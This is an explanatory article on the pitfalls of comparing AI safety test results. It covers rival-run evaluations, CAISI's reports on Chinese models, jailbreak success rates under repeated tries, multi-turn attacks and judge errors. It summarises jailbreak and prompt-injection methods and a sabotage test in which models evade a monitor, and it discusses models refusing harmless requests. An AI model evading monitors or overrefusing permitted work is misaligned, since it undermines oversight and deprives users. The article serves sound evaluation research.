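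The 2025 results don't consistently favor either the tester's own models or its rival's. OpenAI routinely publishes scores for its password tests, so its staff had reason to work on them, but Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 matched o3's perfect score on one of these tests. OpenAI developed nearly all of the 13 simulated work situations by trying to make its own smaller reasoning models misbehave, but it found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

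Results are harder to interpret when the settings are unequal. Anthropic's usual test software passed requests to use tools, such as running a command, as plain text instead of through OpenAI's dedicated channel for them. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with these requests in about 6% of conversations. The software also discarded a reasoning model's private notes between turns. In one test, these handicaps probably made OpenAI's models look safer. The model had to finish an ordinary task and carry out a harmful one without a monitor noticing, which takes skill. The Claude models succeeded at this sabotage much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own software, which hampered OpenAI's models.

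One of OpenAI's tests shows how much a single setting can change the results. OpenAI told each model to act as a math tutor and never give away the answer, then sent messages meant to extract it. GPT-4.1 did much better, scoring above 0.75, when OpenAI put the rule in a developer message, an extra layer of instructions that Claude doesn't have. OpenAI left developer messages out of its main comparison to keep it fair. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off also scored much higher than Opus 4 with reasoning on. OpenAI would have missed that result if it had kept to its default of leaving reasoning on.

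### What a rival brings

Testing by a rival also has advantages. Developers do much of the research on how to test for misbehaviour, and Bowman and colleagues say that much of it is published late or not at all. A rival can therefore try tests that the target's own staff have never seen. It also doesn't rely on the target for income, and it has an incentive to find serious faults.

Testing by mutual agreement adds a further check, because each company knows its rival will be publishing tests of its models too, and an unfair test invites an unfair reply. Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings about how to use each other's models. This gave the engineers who knew each model best a chance to object.

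The arrangement seems to have encouraged candour. Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well behaved as its own models. OpenAI looked for grading errors that had contributed to its own lead on jailbreaks and reported the ones it found. Findings like these deserve more trust than Anthropic's criticism of GPT-4.1 or OpenAI's criticism of Claude's refusals, because their publishers had nothing to gain from them.

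Testing by mutual agreement can also lead companies to go easy on each other. Each company chose which of its tests to run, and neither would have wanted a public dispute. Both also had a newer model to recommend by the time they published. OpenAI says GPT-5 improved on several of the faults Anthropic found, and Anthropic said much the same about Claude Opus 4.1.

Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organising. They thought publishing the test materials would reach more people. Anthropic has published the materials for some of its tests, including the sabotage test, so other evaluators can run them with settings that suit each model.

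### The claim about DeepSeek and biological weapons

On the podcast ChinaTalk in February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed his company's test of whether DeepSeek's R1 model would produce dangerous information about biological weapons. TMTPost's *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025) quotes him calling the model's performance "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested". He added that it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating this information.

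That September, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave some figures in written answers to a committee of Congress (Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*). Anthropic had tested R1-0528, an updated version of R1 that DeepSeek released in May, on 24 expert-level biological weapons questions that specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused four of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Clark says only that the original R1, the model Amodei had described, rarely refused such questions.

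These figures support the claim that DeepSeek's models refused much less often than Claude, but they make the contrast less stark. The member of Congress who asked about the tests had assumed that Claude consistently refuses such requests, when by Clark's count it refused only about half. Clark also writes that the R1 models were not capable of creating materially new risks to national security, so the refusal counts measure only part of the danger.

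Clark doesn't explain how Anthropic counted partial answers, how many times it asked each question, or whether Claude's external filters were on. An outsider would need these details to judge the comparison. Anthropic has good reason to keep the questions themselves secret, but it could have disclosed the details without helping anyone build a weapon.

The same document also makes Anthropic's interest clear. Clark urges Congress to keep DeepSeek from getting the infrastructure it would need to overtake American developers, and he argues for tighter chip export controls. Unlike OpenAI in the summer exercise, DeepSeek wasn't a partner in the testing and had no test of Claude to publish in return.

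CAISI's jailbreak results for R1-0528, published in September 2025, support the same conclusion. Outside evidence might have come much sooner. *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, a Just Security article by someone who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, gives a firsthand account of CAISI testing R1 within a week of its release in January. The results went unpublished for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. So when Amodei spoke, the American government probably already had its own results for the model he described.

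### Rivals' scores in a developer's launch report

Developers often compare a new model with its rivals when they release it. Two Chinese developers did this in 2026, and CAISI tested both models afterwards. The comparisons measured capability, but a table of safety scores can be wrong in the same ways.

DeepSeek's technical report on V4 Pro showed the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's own evaluation (2026) put it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science test, so there is no sign that DeepSeek invented its numbers. DeepSeek chose the tests in its report, while CAISI used a different set that it committed to before seeing the results and that included some non-public tests.

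Two software tests show how much the choice of test can matter. On a public one, V4 Pro solved 74% of the problems and Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The scores fit two explanations. DeepSeek may have trained its model on material that resembled the public test, or the public test may have become too easy to separate good models, so that a harder test would show a wider gap even if nobody had trained for either.

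Z.ai's comparison for GLM-5.2 raises a similar doubt. The company placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models used similar amounts of text. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

A reader of a table that compares a developer's model with a rival's should find out who tested the rival's model. The developer may copy the rival's published score, which the rival probably obtained with settings that suited its model. Or the developer may run the test itself, as Anthropic did with OpenAI's models, in which case it may get the settings wrong. Settings can matter a good deal. In CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. A developer doesn't have to show a rival its score before publication, so a mistake of that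 size can stay in the table until the rival notices it. For a safety score, the reader also needs to know whether the rival's filters were on.

### The American government's tests of Chinese models

CAISI serves a government that wants American companies to win, so readers can ask the same questions about its tests as about a rival developer's. It published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and of GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026.

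The first of these evaluations was the most openly political. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work than agents built on leading American models. In NIST's announcement, the Commerce Secretary called this an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI dominates. In the report itself, however, CAISI described its results as preliminary, acknowledged limitations in its methods and said it was not asserting that any model was superior, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

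Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He builds models with the refusals removed, so he has a stake in the argument too. Some of his objections are sound. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on private benchmarks, and DeepSeek's weaker safeguards may show only that it spent less on safety training. His complaint that CAISI left out other open models is only partly right. CAISI left out the ones he names, such as Llama and Mistral, but it included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

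CAISI's later reports address some of this criticism. CAISI fixed the set of benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance, which prevents it from dropping tests that flatter a Chinese model. It has also published results that don't suit the Commerce Secretary's message. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Its security results for GLM-5.2 were also mixed. None of the 31 public prompt-injection attacks CAISI tried hijacked the model. GLM-5.2 also appeared to resist automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. But it never refused to help develop working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

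CAISI's overall comparison of American and Chinese models is easier to dispute. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart shows American models widening their lead, while an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap. The chart and the index combine different tests, so each could be accurate about what it measures.

For Kimi K3, CAISI worked with Britain's AI Security Institute, which has less reason to promote American companies. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well the model could attack software and computer networks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of developing attacks, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models were unnamed.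 Without the names, nobody can compare Kimi K3 with a particular rival or check whether one very strong model pulled up the average.

A low score on this test also means something different from a low score on a test of safeguards. The institutes switched off the American models' external filters to measure their maximum capability. They found that the American models would be better at hacking if nothing restrained them, which does not suggest that those models are safer.

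Politicians don't always distinguish between these measurements. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) presents CAISI's work on DeepSeek as a way for businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The letter's references include the V4 Pro evaluation, which tested capability and cost but not safeguards. American developers also have an interest in this work. In his answers to Congress, Clark welcomed CAISI's mandate to test models from "foreign adversarial" countries and asked for more support for it.

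Even a reader who trusts CAISI can't tell from the safeguard tests in its GLM-5.2 report why the Chinese models did worse. Only the American models had extra filters, so the difference could come from those filters or from how the developers trained their models. Testing an American open-weight model in the same way would help separate the two. CAISI had one in 2025, gpt-oss, but NIST's announcement gives a single jailbreak figure for all the American models, with no separate result for gpt-oss.

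## What was tested and what the number measures

A model's name can refer to several different systems. "GPT-5.4" may mean the version in the app or the one programmers use, with or without filters, and the developer can change either without announcing it. The score also depends on how many tries the tester allowed, which requests it chose and what it counted as a success.

### The settings to look for

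A report should state these settings for every model it ranks:

- the exact version of the model, and the dates of the test
- whether the tester used the public app or the programming interface
- which filters outside the model were on
- the system prompt, or standing instructions
- the reasoning level
- the maximum length of an answer

The date of a test matters because developers update models without renaming them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily ChatGPT encourages delusions in long conversations with a simulated user. It compared results for GPT-5 from October 2025 with those from an August test that used the same 14 opening messages and the same model name. In August, bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, outweighed good behaviour, such as disagreeing, by about ten to one. In October, good behaviour outweighed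 bad by a similar margin. Fourteen conversations are a small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

The model name used in both tests always points to the latest version. For some models, developers also offer dated versions that don't change. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used the version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025, so others can request the same one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it used whatever version was available at the time, so the test date is the best clue to which version it tested.

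Most people use a chatbot through an app or website, but testers usually prefer the programming interface, or API, because software can send thousands of requests through it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes by sending the same questions through both, within seconds of each other, to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. On nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery, the systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. The route also changed how the systems ranked. On the bias test, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.3 through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lost to it in the app (90.8% to 93.9%).

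Across the nine tests, the correlation between the API ranking and the app ranking averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was lowest where the scores were close together. It was 0.11 on a test where the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on one where they ranged from about 12% to 63%. A large gap between two models in an API test is therefore more likely to hold in the app than a small one.

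Wang and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and they couldn't confirm that each app ran exactly the same model as its API. However, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites a finding that the apps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 moderated sensitive requests more strongly than the APIs did. The app isn't always more cautious, though. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how strongly models endorsed a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored lower on the web (12.6) than through the API (34.7), while Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the web (35.7) than through the API (15.0).

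Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good reported that Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic replied that the nonprofit had done part of its research using the API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said its internal comparison had found similar results on Claude's website. Outsiders may be unable to judge who was right without seeing the API and website results separately.

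Filters can stop an attack that the model alone would not. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) reports that nearly every jailbreak in its tests was detected by at least one filter, so earlier tests of models alone may have overstated how often those attacks would work in practice. Some attacks could still get through, because a developer may not run the filter that catches a given attack, and attackers can look for ways around the filters it does run.

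Developers often keep their apps' system prompts secret, so outsiders struggle to match them. Wang and colleagues added copies that circulate online to their API requests, but the average absolute difference between API and app scores only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. A tester therefore can't recreate an app just by pasting in its supposed system prompt.

A model's reasoning level can greatly affect its test results. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with attacks carried out over several messages. The attacks succeeded 88% of the time with reasoning off and 43% with reasoning on. A ranking that lists only "Grok 4.1 Fast" could correctly report either figure. The effect may differ in other models, so a reader can't adjust a score that was published without the reasoning level.

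Reasoning also uses up some of the permitted length. If a model reaches its limit before it finishes reasoning, it gives no answer, and a tester may mistake this for a refusal. In tests by He and colleagues, reasoning models were allowed 3,072 tokens (words or pieces of words) and other models 1,024. The judge was shown at most the first 1,024 tokens of any answer. Answer length may also affect the scoring. Chouldechova and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark on which attack success rates fell as models wrote longer answers. They suspect judge error, because adding text to the end of a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless.

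### What an attack success rate estimates

Even a report that states every setting may not say what its number is supposed to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues approach this question through a comparison with drug trials. Suppose that 65% of the patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% of those on the old one. Doctors care about these figures because they are estimates of how other patients would do. An attack success rate is likewise an estimate, in this case of the probability that an attack would succeed. The tester has to define that probability by specifying:

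- a criterion of success, which states what kind of answer counts as harmful
- a distribution of requests, which states what harmful things attackers might ask for and how often they would ask for each
- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access, knowledge and number of tries

Together these make up a threat model, a term that security specialists use for a statement of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. In symbols, the probability is

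α = Pr(s(R, P) = 1),

where P is a request drawn at random from the distribution, R is the model's answer when someone attacks it with that request under the stated conditions, and s equals 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The tester never observes α directly. It uses a limited set of requests to represent the distribution and a judge to apply the criterion.

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. First, the probabilities they estimate must be worth comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail this condition, however many patients took part. Second, each rate must validly measure its own probability. This condition fails if the requests don't match the threat model, or if the judge makes more mistakes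 with one model than with the other.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that commonly used automatic evaluators define a successful jailbreak differently, so one may accept an answer that another rejects. A definition can also be precise but useless, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example of calling an answer undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

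Giving two models the same test doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because one developer may have trained its model on the questions. A fair comparison doesn't always require identical tests, either. Someone comparing the risk of abusive speech in English and French would need different questions in each language, but could use the same definition of abusive speech for both.

Under this framework, many comparisons between kinds of harm are also doubtful. If attacks succeed on 5% of weapons requests and 30% of fraud requests, the fraud requests may have been milder, so the result doesn't establish that fraud is the model's weak point. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. The comparison would be more meaningful if both sets of requests were drawn from what real users ask.

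Testers also combine results in different ways. CAISI reported only the best of its 30 jailbreaks for each model, but another tester might count a request as broken if any of the 30 worked on it. Suppose a tester tries three jailbreaks on 30 requests, and each jailbreak works on a different ten. The best single jailbreak has a success rate of 33%, but the "any jailbreak" rate is 100%. The single-jailbreak rate is reasonable for an attacker who picks one jailbreak and reuses it, and the "any jailbreak" rate is reasonable for one who tries them all.

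Publications often leave out such details. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* says the company tracks more than 400 papers and regularly can't reproduce their rates without reconstructing details that most don't disclose. Promptfoo sells red-teaming software that records such details, but Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem when they reviewed the literature.

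### Repeated tries

The number of tries can change a rate more than almost anything else. The arithmetic is the same as for a publisher that runs many tests and hopes for one lucky win. If an attack has probability p of succeeding on each of K independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
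| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99% |

The last column uses 392 tries because of the jailbreaking study that Chouldechova and colleagues repeated from scratch. In that study, Huang and colleagues compared a new jailbreak with the method of adding seemingly random characters that Kolter and Fredrikson helped discover. On a version of Llama 2, the new method's success rate was 0.89 and the older one's was 0.31. But the new method got 392 answers to each request, eight at each of 49 settings of the model, and a program picked the most promising one for the judge. The older method got one answer. Preparing its string of characters took 500 rounds of computation, so it didn't necessarily use less computation overall, but it had far fewer chances to succeed. A fairer test would have tried 392 of the strings produced during those rounds.

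Running the formula backwards doesn't give the true success rate for a single try, because the formula assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed. In fact, some requests work almost every time and others almost never do. For a rate of 0.89 after 392 tries, the formula gives a chance per try of 1 − 0.11^(1/392), or about 0.6%. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the same model, single tries succeeded about 20% of the time at most settings.

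The number of tries per request can reverse a ranking. Suppose a small security firm tries 50 requests once on each model, and 6 succeed on Model A and 12 on Model B. Suppose also that every request has a 12% chance of breaking Model A on any try, while Model B always complies with the same 12 requests and never with the other 38. If the firm tried each request 20 times, about 92% of the requests would break Model A at least once, but Model B's rate would stay at 24%. Model A's rate would go from half of Model B's to almost four times as high. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each request its own probability of success when it estimates the risk from many tries.

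Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed how randomly Llama 2 picked its words. More randomness left the single-try rate about the same, except at the highest settings. But many requests that had almost never succeeded now succeeded occasionally, while others succeeded less often. With 49 tries, an occasional success is enough, so the many-try rate rose.

A tester who repeats a harmful request enough times may not need a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2 exactly as written, 50 times each, with the model's randomness set very high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had tested 17 jailbreaks on the same model with about 50 tries each. The best scored 88%, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges,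 so small differences between their scores mean little, but a jailbreak that scores 60% after 50 tries has not been shown to work better than sending the plain request 50 times.

Allowing many tries is still legitimate, since real attackers don't give up after one refusal, but how much the extra tries add has to be measured. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an automated method that kept revising its attacks succeeded 477 times against Claude Fable 5, and 247 of those successes came at the first step. If every request had the same small chance of success, the successes would have been spread much more evenly over the steps.

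### Comparing attacks on equal terms

He and colleagues propose a simple remedy called Fair-ASR. The tester gives every attack the same maximum number of answers from the target model and reports the success rate at each number up to that limit. Refusals, blocked answers and answers to practice attacks all count towards the limit. They count answers because every attack needs them, any tester can count them, and developers limit how many an attacker can get. Some developers also suspend accounts that keep sending attacks.

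The paper compares 11 attacks on five models, using 200 harmful requests and a limit of 100 answers. On a small Llama model, one attack had a higher success rate than another after five answers, 60.5% to 43.5%. After 100, the other led by 96.0% to 91.5%. A publisher could therefore make either attack look stronger by reporting results at only one of these limits. Attacks with the same final rate can also differ in speed. Two reached 96.0% on this model, but one used an average of 27 answers per request and the other used 18.

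Setting the same limit on answers doesn't settle which attack to use, and that choice can reverse a ranking of models. *Fair ASR* gives an example with 100 answers allowed in each case. One attack had success rates of 92% and 71% against OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, compared with 54.5% against GPT-4o. Another had success rates of 58% and 22.5% against the gpt-oss models, compared with 85% against GPT-4o. A publisher that used only one of these attacks would have reported a clear winner without showing that the result depended on the attack.

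The limit also ignores the price of the answers, the amount of text and the work of writing an attack by hand, as He et al. acknowledge. FAR.AI's ranking partly addresses this by estimating an attacker's costs in money. He et al. also acknowledge that they did not test conversations.

The right limit depends on the threat model. Wang and colleagues kept to 150 questions every three hours when they tested chat apps, partly to respect the developers' limits. At that pace, 392 tries at one request would take about eight hours. A determined attacker with one goal could manage this if the developer didn't suspend the account first, but someone acting on a passing impulse probably wouldn't spend that long.

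### Requests that are not harmful

An attack success rate can be high because the requests were harmless and the model was right to answer them. The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues were meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 kinds of violation. Even without a jailbreak, 31% to 52% succeeded on the first try, depending on the model, and in some categories the figure was above 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were ordinary questions. One, in the adult content category, asked how subscriptions to adult websites work.

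They compared each of the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy, which forbade political campaigning and lobbying. Only one request, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, was a clear violation if the model complied. The Llama 3 model whose answers they reviewed refused it. Seven requests were borderline and two were harmless. One of the harmless ones asked whether the model could help produce a large number of social media posts for a campaign. Llama 3 asked for more information and wrote no posts.

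Most of the borderline requests asked whether the model could do something forbidden, without giving it enough detail to do it. Others depended on whether general advice counts as helping with a campaign. Another reader might therefore accept anywhere from one to eight of the ten requests. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as evidence of a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

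Harmless requests in a test can distort the ranking of models as well as inflate their scores. Suppose 40 of a tester's 100 requests are harmless, and two models each comply with 10% of the 60 harmful ones. If the first model answers all the harmless requests and the second refuses half of them, their attack success rates are 46% and 26%. The second model appears much safer because it refuses more harmless requests, which only makes it less useful.

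A tester can check for this problem by first sending the requests without any attack, as Promptfoo recommends. If many of them succeed, either the model's safeguards are weak or the requests are poor, and a reader would need to see some examples to tell which. The benchmark organisation MLCommons builds this check into its test. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), it screens requests by trying them on several systems, has people review them, and then sends each one both plainly and as a jailbreak. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, so more than half of the second figure would have been there without any jailbreaks.

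Three large systems in the MLCommons test gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak attempts than to plain requests. They may have detected the jailbreaks, or they may have failed to interpret the disguised requests, as seems to have happened when OpenAI attacked Claude in Guarani. A system that does better only under attack still has a problem, because plain requests are the easiest for an ordinary user to send.

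### One message or a conversation

Many benchmarks are single-turn tests, which score a model's answer to one message. In a multi-turn test, the attacker continues the conversation and adapts to the model's replies. Conley and Chang ran both on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent 2,006 single messages to each model. For the multi-turn test, they made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about five attacks per conversation. They tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product might have.

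The table gives the attack success rates for nine of the models, from the lowest single-turn rate to the highest.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
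| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest rate of the 15 models on single messages and the lowest in conversations. GPT-5.4 was among the best on single messages, but its rate was about nine times as high in conversations. For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Conley and Chang suggest that a gap of this size should prompt a manual review before a company deploys the model.

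The results for Amazon's Nova models don't fit the paper's subtitle, which refers to closed models collapsing "under iterative pressure". An attacker can begin a conversation with the best single message, so a longer conversation shouldn't make success less likely if everything else stays the same. The Nova models' lower rates in the multi-turn test suggest that the two tests differed in more than length, perhaps in their requests or wording. The multi-turn rate also counts each attack within a conversation, so an attacker who fails four times and then succeeds could add only one success in five attempts. The study gives good evidence that the two tests rank models differently, but weaker evidence that persistence itself caused the change for any particular model.

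Some of the multi-turn differences between models are too large and consistent to depend on one style of attack. Conley and Chang divided the conversations into five broad strategies. The strategies' average success rates ranged only from 20% to 30%, but the best and worst models were at least 79 percentage points apart on every strategy. Grok without reasoning did badly against all five.

Cisco's team deliberately included messages known to succeed often, so these rates aren't estimates of how often attacks succeed in everyday use. Profanity, specialised advice and hate speech were among the kinds of content with the highest single-turn rates. A children's tutoring service might care a lot about profanity, while a company worried about weapons or hacking would need separate figures for those requests.

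A buyer also needs to know how people will use the model. The single-turn test is the closer match for software that sends each customer email to the model once, with no follow-up. On that test, Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning look about equally weak. For a public chatbot, the multi-turn test is more relevant, and it puts those two models at opposite ends of the ranking.

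## Scoring errors and chance

A published attack success rate can be wrong even when the tester chose sensible requests and settings. The judge may have scored some answers wrongly, and in a small test, chance may have raised or lowered the rate. Testing more requests reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. If a report gives the right figures, a reader can estimate both effects with a calculator.

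### The judge's two errors

A judge can flag a harmless answer as a successful attack, or it can miss a harmful one. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags. If α is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, here called X and Y. The true attack success rate, α, is 0.50 for both. The same judge scores both, with a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on X, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on Y.

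- System X: 0.76 × 0.50 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.46
- System Y: 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.60

A ranking would put X 14 points ahead of an equally safe rival. The judge's overall accuracy would give no warning, because it is 80% on both systems. A bigger test would make the mistake more convincing. With 1,000 requests per system, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 10 to 18 points. (A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time, provided the scoring is right.)

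Real judges also make more errors on some models than on others. OpenAI's grader misgraded Claude's polite redirections more often than it misgraded answers from OpenAI's own models. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that span several messages, compared the judge Llama Guard with human labels on five models. The judge matched the human labels on 77% of answers from DeepSeek-7B and 93% of those from Llama 3.1-8B.

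The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a simple rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the attacks, the rates were 64% and 36%.

False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed, as with the safest models. Suppose the true success rate is 2%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The measured rate will be 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the answers counted as successes will be harmless.

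### Correcting the score

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For System X this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50, and for System Y it gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50, so the false gap disappears. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

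To measure the judge's error rates, the tester has to have people label a sample of answers as harmful or harmless. The harmful answers show how often the judge detects harm, and the harmless ones show how often it raises a false alarm. The sample must include answers the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because otherwise the tester can't find the harmful answers it missed.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to calculate the uncertainty that remains after the correction. If the judge reports a rate r on n answers, and people have labelled m₀ harmless answers and m₁ harmful ones, the variance of the corrected rate is about

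[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

Suppose people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers from each of Systems X and Y. Even if the judge then scores an unlimited number of further answers, each corrected rate will be uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, and the difference between them by about 13. Getting each rate to within 5 points would take about 650 labels per system. To reduce this work, Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, perhaps ten answers of each kind, and then labelling more of whichever kind adds most to the uncertainty.

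Harmful answers can also be hard to find. If attacks succeed 4% of the time, a tester needs about 2,500 attempts to collect 100 harmful answers, and someone has to read every response. Measuring the judge's errors on one model and reusing them for the rest would save work, but it can distort comparisons. For example, correcting System Y's score with System X's error rates would give (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or about 0.73, and widen the false gap from 14 points to 23.

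*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure in real data, though on exam questions rather than jailbreaks. In biology, the true score of the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points higher than that of Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points lower, with a confidence interval that wrongly excluded zero. Measuring the error rates separately for each model fixed that mistake, but the interval then ran from about −64 to +53 points. The judge was so poor at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones that the correction magnified the uncertainty.

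Fiedler recommends comparing TPR − FPR across models as a warning sign. That check would miss the problem with Systems X and Y, because TPR − FPR is 0.60 for both. Readers need to see the two error rates separately, as Fiedler also advises.

The labelled answers must also resemble the answers in the test. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the judge missed 16.4% of harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones when its makers checked it. If those error rates applied to the whole benchmark, the average score would be at least 37.9%, but under attack it was 18.65%. The checked answers were probably harder to judge than most. MLCommons warns against treating its absolute rates as precise but considers the judge stable enough to compare systems. Such comparisons are reasonable only if the judge makes similar errors on every system.

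### What studies of judges have found

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 answers, each labelled by three people. One judge was a classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful answers. The other three were small general-purpose models that Gao asked for a "Yes" or "No" verdict. About 45% of the answers were harmful according to a majority of the three people. The last column of the table is calculated from Gao's other figures.

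| Judge | Harmful answers it flagged | Flagged answers that were harmful | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

The same answers could therefore yield a headline figure of 53% or 3%. Larger models would probably do better than these three, and Gao did not try to improve their instructions. The classifier also had an advantage, because its developers built this set of answers to validate it.

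Gao recommends multiplying a reported rate by the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, known as precision. This works fairly well for the classifier, lowering its rate from 53% to 44%. As Gao acknowledges, it doesn't correct the rate from a judge that misses most harmful answers. Qwen2.5-7B's 8% would stay at about 8%, although the true rate is 45%.

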